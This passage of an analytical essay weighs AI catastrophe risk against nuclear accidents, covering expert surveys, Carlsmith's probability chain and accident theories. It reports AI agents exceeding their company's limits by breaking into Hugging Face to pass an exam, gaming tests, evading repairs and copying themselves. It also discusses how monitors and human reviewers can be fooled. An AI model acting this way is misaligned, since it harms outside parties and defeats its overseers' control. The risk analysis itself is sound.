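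The answers also shift with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts asked some of the researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice the figure for AI causing such an outcome in any way. It should have been no higher, since losing control is only one of the ways. Different people answered the two versions, but the most likely explanation is that a specific scenario makes an outcome seem more probable. In the peer-reviewed version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

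In the 2024 survey, the same experts gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, says AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Since experts' answers about their own subject can differ this much, their estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe deserve little weight beyond the first digit.

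Only about 10 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, although the survey probably also included too few staff from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard put the risk at about 50 percent on average before the event began.

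Few AI researchers bring up extinction unless they are asked about it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named it as their greatest worry when asked an open question, compared with 11 percent who named malicious use. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about problems that are already happening. But it suggests that asking about extinction directly makes the risk seem more prominent in researchers' minds than it usually is.

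Sceptics in these surveys may also never have considered the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many people who are highly skilled at machine learning know little about basic AI safety ideas, such as instrumental convergence. But the people who have studied the case most closely often did so because they were already worried, so neither group is ideally placed to judge the risk.

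Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than humans' answers did. He thinks the models are probably repeating published human estimates, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI spent weeks in discussion, looking for questions that might change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, and neither group changed its estimate much. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about one point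 of the 20-point gap on average. Experiments like Palisade's therefore matter less to this disagreement than one might expect. The groups disagree about both whether a dangerous system can exist and how the world would respond to one.

### "Intelligence brings no drive to dominate"

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but disagrees with both about the danger. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two occur together in humans. Our ancestors lived in groups where status affected survival, so evolution gave us a desire for it. AI systems did not evolve this way. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human without any wish to dominate.

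Stuart Russell replied in a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook, arguing for instrumental convergence with the example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and can't do so if people switch it off. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to avoid being switched off once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

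The events of July 2026 gave some support to both LeCun and Russell. Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered to end their own runs, which fits LeCun's premise. But hundreds of its agents attacked another company to do well in an exam, despite OpenAI's stated limits. This is very close to Russell's example of the coffee robot.

LeCun's argument works better against extinction than against a lesser disaster. Agents whose only goal is to pass an exam would probably stop once they had passed, since they would have no reason to keep control of the internet. But they could still black out a city before then. To cause extinction, a system would need a goal that it could never complete, or one that people would always obstruct.

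LeCun does not seem to have changed his mind. An Axios article from September 2026, after the break-ins, includes his view that every estimate is a wild guess but that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The remark is undated and doesn't mention the incidents.

### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers may invent a method in months, but companies then have to turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and power stations have to reorganise their work around those products. Organisations move especially slowly where mistakes can kill people, partly because regulators require them to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this slow pace leaves time to discover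 faults while they are still small.

These sceptics also reject the idea that safety depends on giving AI the right goals. Engineers already control unreliable components and people by restricting what they can do, monitoring them, keeping records and installing automatic cut-outs. Nobody would put a system in charge of something important until it had worked reliably on less important tasks. An AI that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a global disaster would have failed long before then at simpler jobs, such as running a warehouse.

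One weakness of this argument is that slow adoption does not protect against harm that a model causes before customers adopt it. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, because OpenAI had not released it. A developer is always the first to use its own model, and has no reason to wait for regulators or retrain a workforce before doing so.

The other weakness is that a clean record at the warehouse proves little about a model that can recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra often seems to. Human employees present the same problem, but employers have long experience of how people behave after probation.

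The July attack is evidence both for and against the broader claim that ordinary engineering can control AI. The conventional safeguards in OpenAI's public products would probably have prevented most of it, but OpenAI ran the test without them. Narayanan and Kapoor appear to be right about what engineering can do, but their argument is weaker if it assumes that companies in a race will use such safeguards. Their essay predates the break-ins by 15 months, so it doesn't take them into account.

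The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel leans towards the sceptics' view of how fast AI will progress. According to Portfolio, the experts expect generative AI to assist with about 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, and the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

### The base rate for cyberattacks

Forecasters usually start with the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. For cyber disasters, the record is reassuring. NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost about $10 billion. The Russian malware hit Ukraine in June 2017 through an update to accounting software, then spread to companies worldwide, including the shipping line Maersk. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI cites the $10 billion figure in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published by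 Transformer in 2025. He adds that even very large attacks usually cost only hundreds of millions, which is not much "in the grand scheme of things".

To put rough numbers on the argument, suppose NotPetya was the only attack of its size in 30 years, and that attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare, as is common with disasters. A $100 billion attack would then come about once in 300 years, and the chance of one by the end of 2050 would be around 8 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 62 percent, but their question also covered accidents and any event with 50 deaths, which accounts for some of the difference. Most of the rest must come from a belief that AI will break the historical pattern. Amodei's swarm would do "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage, at least 20 times as much as NotPetya.

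Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, gave Transformer the obvious reply that nobody has used systems like these before, so there is no database of past cases and people "might feel safer than we are". On its own, this argument could be used to defend any prediction. It becomes persuasive when there is evidence that the old pattern is already changing, and some such evidence has emerged since she spoke.

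Halstead's case relied partly on what AI could not yet do. He said that a serious attack requires long, varied and independent work in unfamiliar systems, which was "a very high capability bar". Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, said in the same article that the results of experiments in telling an AI to break into a network "aren't great". Within a year, Palisade's copying experiment and the attack on Hugging Face had made that part of the argument out of date. Schneier had expected AI to improve ("It'll get better"), and these events don't contradict his longer-term view. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because a weakness that a defender finds and repairs is gone for good.

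So far the damage has been limited, and the break-ins of 2026 cost far less than $10 billion. Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion a year, but they came from many separate frauds and thefts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predict losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. Those losses would be large, but they would build up steadily and would not bring a country to a halt.

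A base rate for attacks also cannot measure the risk of extinction, because extinction would leave no one to record it. Anyone who cites NotPetya to dismiss that risk assumes that the worst possible case resembles the worst case so far.

### Does talk of doom serve the companies?

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, thinks AI companies warn of disaster partly because calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is powerful. He told the Associated Press that the scenarios are "sci-fi", and that they tempt the leading companies because talk of them "helps them recruit certain types of folks". He said this in September 2026, so the summer's break-ins had not changed his mind. Guerrero-Saade himself sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the Los Angeles Times article that carries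 the interview.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic that month set off the public debate, had already tried to answer the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. Hinton also left his job before speaking out. Mary Phuong, who still works at Google DeepMind, tells viewers of a Palisade Research interview series to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series.

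Staff can sincerely fear disaster and still be wrong. Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruitment raises a better objection than the accusation of dishonesty. If warnings of doom attract staff who already fear it, widespread fear among them mainly reflects whom the companies hired. Palisade's interviews also have a selection problem, because Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that people from safety teams are over-represented.

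The best reply comes from outside the companies, in AI Impacts' survey of researchers who have published conference papers. Most of them gain nothing when OpenAI or Anthropic looks powerful, yet half put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Academics may have their own reasons to think their subject important, but the financial motive that Guerrero-Saade suspects can't explain their answers. That motive is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own products, but it doesn't change the probability of a disaster.

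### Carlsmith's six steps

Most of the individual estimates are single numbers with no working shown. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead broke the question of how likely a disaster is by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
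|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable price, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outdo humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
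| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth row is more relevant to an AI Chernobyl than the well-known result of about 5 percent. It implies a 14 percent chance of an accident that does a trillion dollars of damage, and in more than half of those cases humanity keeps control. So even on Carlsmith's figures, a loss of control on that scale would more often be what Stix and colleagues call Bounded than what they call Strict.

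Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. A reader who thinks that the first two premises have already come true, or nearly so, can set both to 100 percent. The remaining four premises then give about a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, and the chance of a trillion-dollar accident rises to 26 percent.

The method shows people which premises they disagree about. A follower of LeCun would give the third premise a lower probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor would do the same for the fourth and fifth. But small changes in the estimates have a large effect on the answer. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten points lifts it to 12 percent, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise like these deserves 40 or 50 percent.

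Long chains of probabilities can also make the answer too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the following year. The stages were not independent, because a candidate strong enough to get through the first three was likely to get through the rest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for decades, made a similar complaint about Carlsmith's calculation. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the earlier safeguards have all failed, and 40 percent may be far too low for what happens next. Carlsmith was aware of the problem, but it is hard to imagine such a world fully enough to correct for it.

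The chain covers only AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes, so a full estimate of the risk would also have to include wars, engineered diseases and other deliberate misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 article that a probability should influence policy only if it comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Neither exists for extinction by AI, so the six numbers and their product are judgements rather than measurements.

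### What reactor engineers could count

Nuclear engineers multiply probabilities in much the same way, but with better data. The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His team started from a possible fault, such as a broken pipe, and listed the systems that would have to fail for the core to melt. They worked out each system's failure rate from the failure records of its parts. If a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and its backup does too, both should fail together once in 10,000 attempts.

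One study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The world's power reactors have since run for roughly that long in total, so the estimate can be checked, though the result depends on which accidents are counted.

| Which accidents count | Number | Experience (reactor-years) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400's prediction | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
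| American water-cooled reactors: Three Mile Island | 1 | About 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Worldwide, by event: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | About 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Worldwide, by reactor: the same, with three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | About 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus four smaller melts in the United States, Switzerland and France between 1966 and 1980 | 9 | About 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

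Every count is three to nine times worse than the prediction. The American row is the fairest test, because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and never claimed to cover an RBMK. It is also the weakest, because at the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 there would still be about a 22 percent chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more events worldwide at that rate would be about 8 percent. The estimate was probably too optimistic, but it was not absurd for a first attempt.

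Fukushima shows how such a calculation can go wrong. In 2011 one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. Two generators that each fail once in 100 attempts offer little protection if the same wave can reach both. WASH-1400 allowed for such shared causes, but reviewers in 1978 concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. Carlsmith's chain is open to the same criticism, because a company under enough pressure to skip one safeguard will probably skip others.

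AI has no equivalent of the right-hand columns of that table, because nobody has agreed what to count as a meltdown or what should replace the reactor-year. Anthropic found three break-ins in the first 141,000 transcripts it searched, or about one in 47,000. Dividing all four of its known cases by the 481 million transcripts in its second search gives a rate of about one in 120 million. Neither rate helps much in predicting the next break-in, because most transcripts record work in which an agent has no occasion to attack anybody.

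AI models also keep changing. A pump's record is useful because next year's pump will be much the same, but a developer may replace its best model every few months with one that has new skills and perhaps new faults. The absence of a disaster so far does not prove much either. ChatGPT has been public for almost four years. Even if the risk of a disaster had been 20 percent a year, there would have been a 41 percent chance of getting through four years without one.

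After the 1978 review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to learn from near-accidents by going through its reports of minor failures and estimating how close each had come to melting a core. METR's proposal for a systematic log of AI incidents could make similar estimates possible for AI, if companies also recorded how many agents they ran, with what permissions and on what tasks. Without those records, a longer list of incidents might mean that agents had become more dangerous, or only that companies were running more of them.

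## Where does the comparison with Chernobyl hold, and where does it fail?

Without accident statistics for AI, people reason from single disasters in other industries. Whether Chernobyl is a good comparison depends on why it happened. Sociologists and engineers have three main theories of such accidents, which differ on whether an organisation can prevent them.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after Three Mile Island and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in.

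*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, classes a dam as simple but tightly coupled, because everyone understands what has happened when it breaks but nobody can stop the water. It classes a university as complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so a few small failures can combine in a way that no designer foresaw and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, even if they are rare.

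Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure alone, but the combination produced correct yet misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators." He thought society should abandon, shrink or redesign any system whose normal accidents could kill hundreds of people.

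But Perrow did not regard Chernobyl as a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed serious management failures that the technology had not made inevitable. Hinton therefore pairs two accidents that Perrow's theory puts in different categories.

An AI company that runs thousands of agents has many complex interactions. OpenAI meant its shared software library only to supply software, but agents used it as a message board and a route to the internet. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports Maas's argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers are in a race and have other goals besides safety.

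In July 2026, however, the coupling was loose. Two weeks passed between the alarm of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have stopped the test at any point and accepted a delay. By Perrow's criteria the attack was avoidable, which makes it more like Chernobyl than Three Mile Island. Coupling would be much tighter if agents were running a payment system or a power grid, because operators couldn't simply pause everything while they investigated.

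### Organisations that seldom fail

Other researchers asked why some organisations with dangerous technology have so few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where a young crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway. Almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues credit the Navy's success partly to constant retraining and partly to an unusual rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior, and is not punished for being wrong.

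In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied this research on high-reliability organisations to AI. These organisations study every near miss and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting unless the surrounding organisation can meet this standard.

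OpenAI did not meet this standard on 27 June, when staff saw agents using the library as a route to other machines and advised that the test could continue. An aircraft carrier crew would have stopped work before debating whether it was safe to go on. OpenAI then repaired the library without understanding why the message board mattered, so it learned only part of what it could have from the near miss.

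Someone also has to have the authority to stop. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, compiled a description of a typical AI developer from companies' published safety rules and other public documents. They found a named role with the power to extend a model's use inside the company before an audit, but none with the power to cut it back. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, a junior sailor can cancel a landing but can't order one. Companies may well have someone who can cut back a model's use and not have said so publicly.

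In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the carriers prove much, arguing that the systems in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. Safety was also nearly the only goal, whereas most organisations have something to produce or sell.

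Their most telling objection for AI is about technical knowledge. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work, which no AI developer can claim. A rule that anyone may stop a test would have helped OpenAI in June and would be easy to adopt. But the carriers' safety record isn't evidence that good habits can make a technology safe when its makers don't understand it.

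### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the three critics, has her own theory. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told Control, an industrial automation magazine. The Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, crashed even though its legs and software both worked as intended. As it descended, its unfolding legs produced a brief false signal. The software, following its specification, treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines.

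Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. To keep a system within safe limits, somebody has to know what state it is in, have a way to change that state, and act in time. An accident happens when one of these is missing, even if no part has broken.

She and her colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was adding backups. He was right that backups make a system more complicated and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts. They can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do with lifeboats.

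This theory fits both Chernobyl and the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, the people in charge had the power to stop the test but poorly understood what was happening. The operators at Chernobyl could not readily see how few control rods were left in the core, and the OpenAI staff on call received the alarm but misjudged what it meant.

INSAG-7 found that the Chernobyl crew broke the rule on the minimum number of control rods, though probably without knowing it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the disaster to show that a system can fail when all its parts work as intended, but it goes too far in stating that investigators found no departure from procedure.

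Carlucci and colleagues used Leveson's method to look for hazards in advance at an imagined company whose agents write its software. One hazard they found is that staff shut down an agent only after it has done harm, because a warning arrives late or approval takes too long. OpenAI's target is to alert staff within 30 minutes. Each step in Palisade's chain of copies took about 54 minutes, so an alert sent 30 minutes into the first step would leave staff about 24 minutes to read it, understand it and act before that step ended.

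They also used a related method to study how good controls weaken over time. Staff grant exceptions to the rules and delete alarms that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers doesn't grow with the agents' output. The same pressures weaken every control at once. Reviewers may also read an agent's explanation of its code before they read the code. Suppose an automatic monitor and a human reviewer each miss one dangerous change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous change in 100 gets past both. If a persuasive explanation leads the reviewer to miss half of the changes the monitor missed, one in 20 gets past both.

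Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that any of this happens at a real company. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the same approach, adds that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every hazard. Leveson's theory is also so broad that almost any accident can be described as a failure of control after it happens. The theory is mainly useful for showing a company what to check beforehand.

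### The comparison point by point

| Feature | Chernobyl | AI developers in 2026 | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-amplifying process | Steam raised the power, which made more steam | Agents drew in other agents, but none copied itself | Partly |
| Safeguards off for a test | Emergency cooling and one automatic shutdown | Filters, review by a second model, stricter instructions | Yes |
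| Flaws known in advance | Warnings in 1975 and 1983 | Warnings in May and June | Yes |
| Pressure of schedule | Haste to build reactors and supply electricity | Competition between companies | Probably |
| Secrecy | Other plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident | Public reports within weeks | Mostly not |
| Harm to outsiders | Deaths among firefighters, 135,000 people evacuated | Stolen data and code, deleted records | In kind but not in scale |

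The spread of the Hugging Face attack looked like a chain reaction because each agent that joined the message board made the board more useful to the next one. But only agents that OpenAI had launched could join, so the company set the maximum number that could take part. A closer equivalent to a runaway reactor would be AI copies spreading on ordinary networks, with each copy producing more than one new copy on average. Nobody has reported this.

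Switched-off safeguards are perhaps the most popular parallel, but they mattered more at OpenAI than at Chernobyl. INSAG-7 judged that neither of the two safeguards switched off at Chernobyl would have saved the reactor, whereas OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have prevented most of the attack.

The known flaws differ in how easily engineers could have fixed them. Soviet designers had worked out fixes for the RBMK reactor years before the accident but did not carry them out. OpenAI could have cut its agents off from the shared library, but nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a model from tending to cheat when its task is impossible.

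Kroll and colleagues write that the Politburo pushed for nuclear power stations to be built faster, which led the industry to play down hazards. They add that the delay on the day of the test helped nearby factories meet their production quotas. They see the same haste in the AI "race" and its short product cycles. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests quickly, within days of replacing the library, but this doesn't prove that a deadline was the reason.

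The comparison is weakest on secrecy. Soviet experts did not acknowledge the flaw in the control rods until 1987, while OpenAI published a detailed report five weeks after its announcement and let outsiders in for six days. But some important questions remain open. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour and whether a company's planned remedies would address the cause. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

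Even a match on all six points would not show that a disaster is likely. *Accidents, Normal* describes how accident investigators often make the mistake of blaming two suspicious conditions at a plant without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. Many organisations are rushed, secretive and ignore warnings, but very few of them cause a disaster like Chernobyl.

A disaster also needs bad luck. After a leak of poisonous gas killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in American industry over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because of differences in the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses. The resemblances to Chernobyl are therefore more useful for deciding what AI companies should fix than for predicting what will happen if they don't.

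### What scholars use nuclear parallels for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about the bomb, including the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the arms race and the treaties that followed. Hatz sorts the works into four groups, only one of which deals with domestic safety regulation, and the works in that group cover nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance. So scholars have given the comparison with Chernobyl much less attention than its popularity in the press might suggest.

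Critics of nuclear parallels say that AI has countless uses while a bomb has one, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that a parallel can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new situation precisely. It can also show which policies won't work for AI and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss.

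Her defence is persuasive for those purposes, but it doesn't cover forecasts such as Hinton's, which depend on similar causes operating in both industries. Several scholars in Hatz's review also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a history that happened only once.

### Goals, copies and repairs

The most dangerous difference is that an agent pursues a goal and can adapt. When engineers changed the RBMK's control rods, the reactor could not adapt to the change, but OpenAI's agents got round the repairs to the library within two days. Engineers usually design safety systems against faults that occur by chance. Several imperfect barriers protect well against such faults if they seldom all fail at once, but they protect much less well against an agent that is searching for gaps.

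Safety science so far offers little help with an AI that works against its controls. Carlucci and colleagues concede that their method for studying worn-out controls assumes that nobody is working against those controls. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, because they think danger arises from how people, organisations and machines interact. They are right that OpenAI's own arrangements made the July attack possible, but the analysis should also include the AI, since it was the one component looking for a way around the others.

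The ability to pursue goals can also make AI safer. Unlike a reactor, a model can follow instructions, and clearer ones often improve its behavior. One of OpenAI's agents also classified the attack as malicious and did not take part.

AI developers also lack a theory like reactor physics. Engineers can calculate when a reactor will become prompt critical and design it to stay well below that point, but no one can calculate how much training in persistence will make an agent break into another company's systems. Reactor physics did not prevent the accident at Unit 4, because the designers got a crucial calculation wrong. But engineers were able to use it to find the mistake and work out how many extra absorbers would correct it.

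AI is also more dangerous because anyone can copy a model's weights once they are public, whereas reactor fuel is heavy, radioactive and impossible to duplicate. Hatz cites research on controlling the supply of AI chips, according to which the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Distance offers less protection too. The wind can carry poison away from a town, but an attack over the internet can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door.

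Other differences make AI safer. The surge at Chernobyl took about four seconds, too short a time for anyone to intervene, while the attack on Hugging Face went on for days. Hugging Face could withdraw the agents' access and OpenAI could replace the library, but no one could recover the radioactive material that escaped from Chernobyl, and the area around the plant is still largely closed. A reactor core is also dangerous in itself, while an agent can do little harm without access to something that matters, and an operator can remove that access.

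Some harm from software is irreversible. A company can't recall stolen data, and restoring the power doesn't help a patient who died during a blackout. Repairs can also create new problems. If a developer replaces a faulty model with a better one, the monitors may still be set up for the old model's behavior, a gap that Carlucci and colleagues highlight.

On balance, AI is easier to bring back under control than a reactor, as long as it runs on machines that its developer or another responsible owner controls. Most of the advantages would disappear if copies ran on machines that nobody was watching.

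### Does safety have to lie in the design?

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares today's AI models to early nuclear reactors, which had inherent weaknesses that engineers tried to control by adding safety devices. After Chernobyl, engineers saw that this was not enough, and research turned to reactors that were safe by design. AI developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and teach it to behave well only afterwards. Aydin and colleagues call the result "lipstick on a pig", because users can often get past the good behaviour with a cleverly worded request.

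They want to teach values from the start. Developers would use existing models to rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator, who learns from teachers and relatives and moves from simple lessons to hard moral questions. A passage on forestry might become a conversation with a grandfather who also talks about caring for the land. They hope this would make the new model's knowledge and values very hard to separate.

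The history of Chernobyl supports the general idea, because the shutdown rods, a safety device, were part of the flaw and probably made the surge much worse. But the Soviets combined the two approaches in their remedy, changing the core and making the shutdown system faster, and other RBMK reactors then ran for decades.

For AI the proposal is untested, and Aydin and colleagues present it only as an idea to consider. Engineers can measure whether boiling strengthens or weakens a reactor's chain reaction, but they have no comparable measurement for a model's values. The model might also learn to recite the grandfather's lessons without acting on them. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, a model misbehaved even after it had apparently absorbed documents meant to prevent misbehaviour. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the proposal, because the experiment did not rewrite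 the whole training text.

"Design" can also mean the design of the whole operation, as it does for Leveson. OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by running the test on machines with no shared library and no physical connection to the internet. Companies can make changes like this now, without waiting for research on giving models deeper values to succeed.

### The Morris worm and the CrowdStrike outage

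Two computer failures are worth comparing with Chernobyl. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that nobody could block it by making a machine falsely report that it had one. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. By a rough guess at the time, the worm affected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the message reached few people in time, partly because the worm had disrupted the network.

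On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Kroll and colleagues, who mention the outage without naming the company, say that it stopped a large fraction of the world's computers, but Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. This small share caused widespread disruption because so many of the machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

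| | Chernobyl | Morris worm | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A flawed design and a badly run test | One person's misjudged program | A trusted supplier's faulty update |
| How the harm spread | Wind carried radioactive material | The program copied itself | The supplier sent the update to customers |
| Time needed for most repairs | Decades | Days | Days |
| Closest danger from AI | A developer ignores warnings about its own system | Copies spread beyond their maker's control | Many services depend on one model |

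The Morris worm is the best guide to self-replication. It shows how a small misjudgement about the rate of copying can turn a nuisance into an emergency, and how a maker can lose control of a program even if it has no goals or intelligence. Administrators cleaned up the network within days, which gives some grounds for optimism. But the worm had a fixed set of attacks, so they knew which vulnerabilities to close. The Toronto researchers' adaptive worm would be harder to remove.

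The CrowdStrike outage is closer to the disaster that the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters most often expected, in which AI introduces errors into critical infrastructure. If thousands of banks and hospitals came to rely on the same model, one bad update could disable them all at once, without an attacker or a misaligned goal. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 2024 outage directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, so a similar AI failure could be very expensive even if it lasted only a few days.

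Chernobyl remains the better comparison for what went wrong inside OpenAI, where people had warnings, misread them and carried on with a test. But it is the only one of the three that killed people immediately and left land unusable, so the comparison exaggerates what AI has done so far. None of the three involved a system that detected a repair and looked for another way in. The nearest precedent for that is a human intruder. Security teams have decades of practice against human intruders, but never against 700 working together around the clock.

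## Would a disaster make governments act?

The executive whom Stuart Russell quoted thought that only a Chernobyl-scale disaster would make governments regulate AI. The history of nuclear power only partly supports this view. New rules followed both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the United States was regulating nuclear power before either accident. It had been licensing private reactors since the 1950s, and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island.

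### What two nuclear accidents changed

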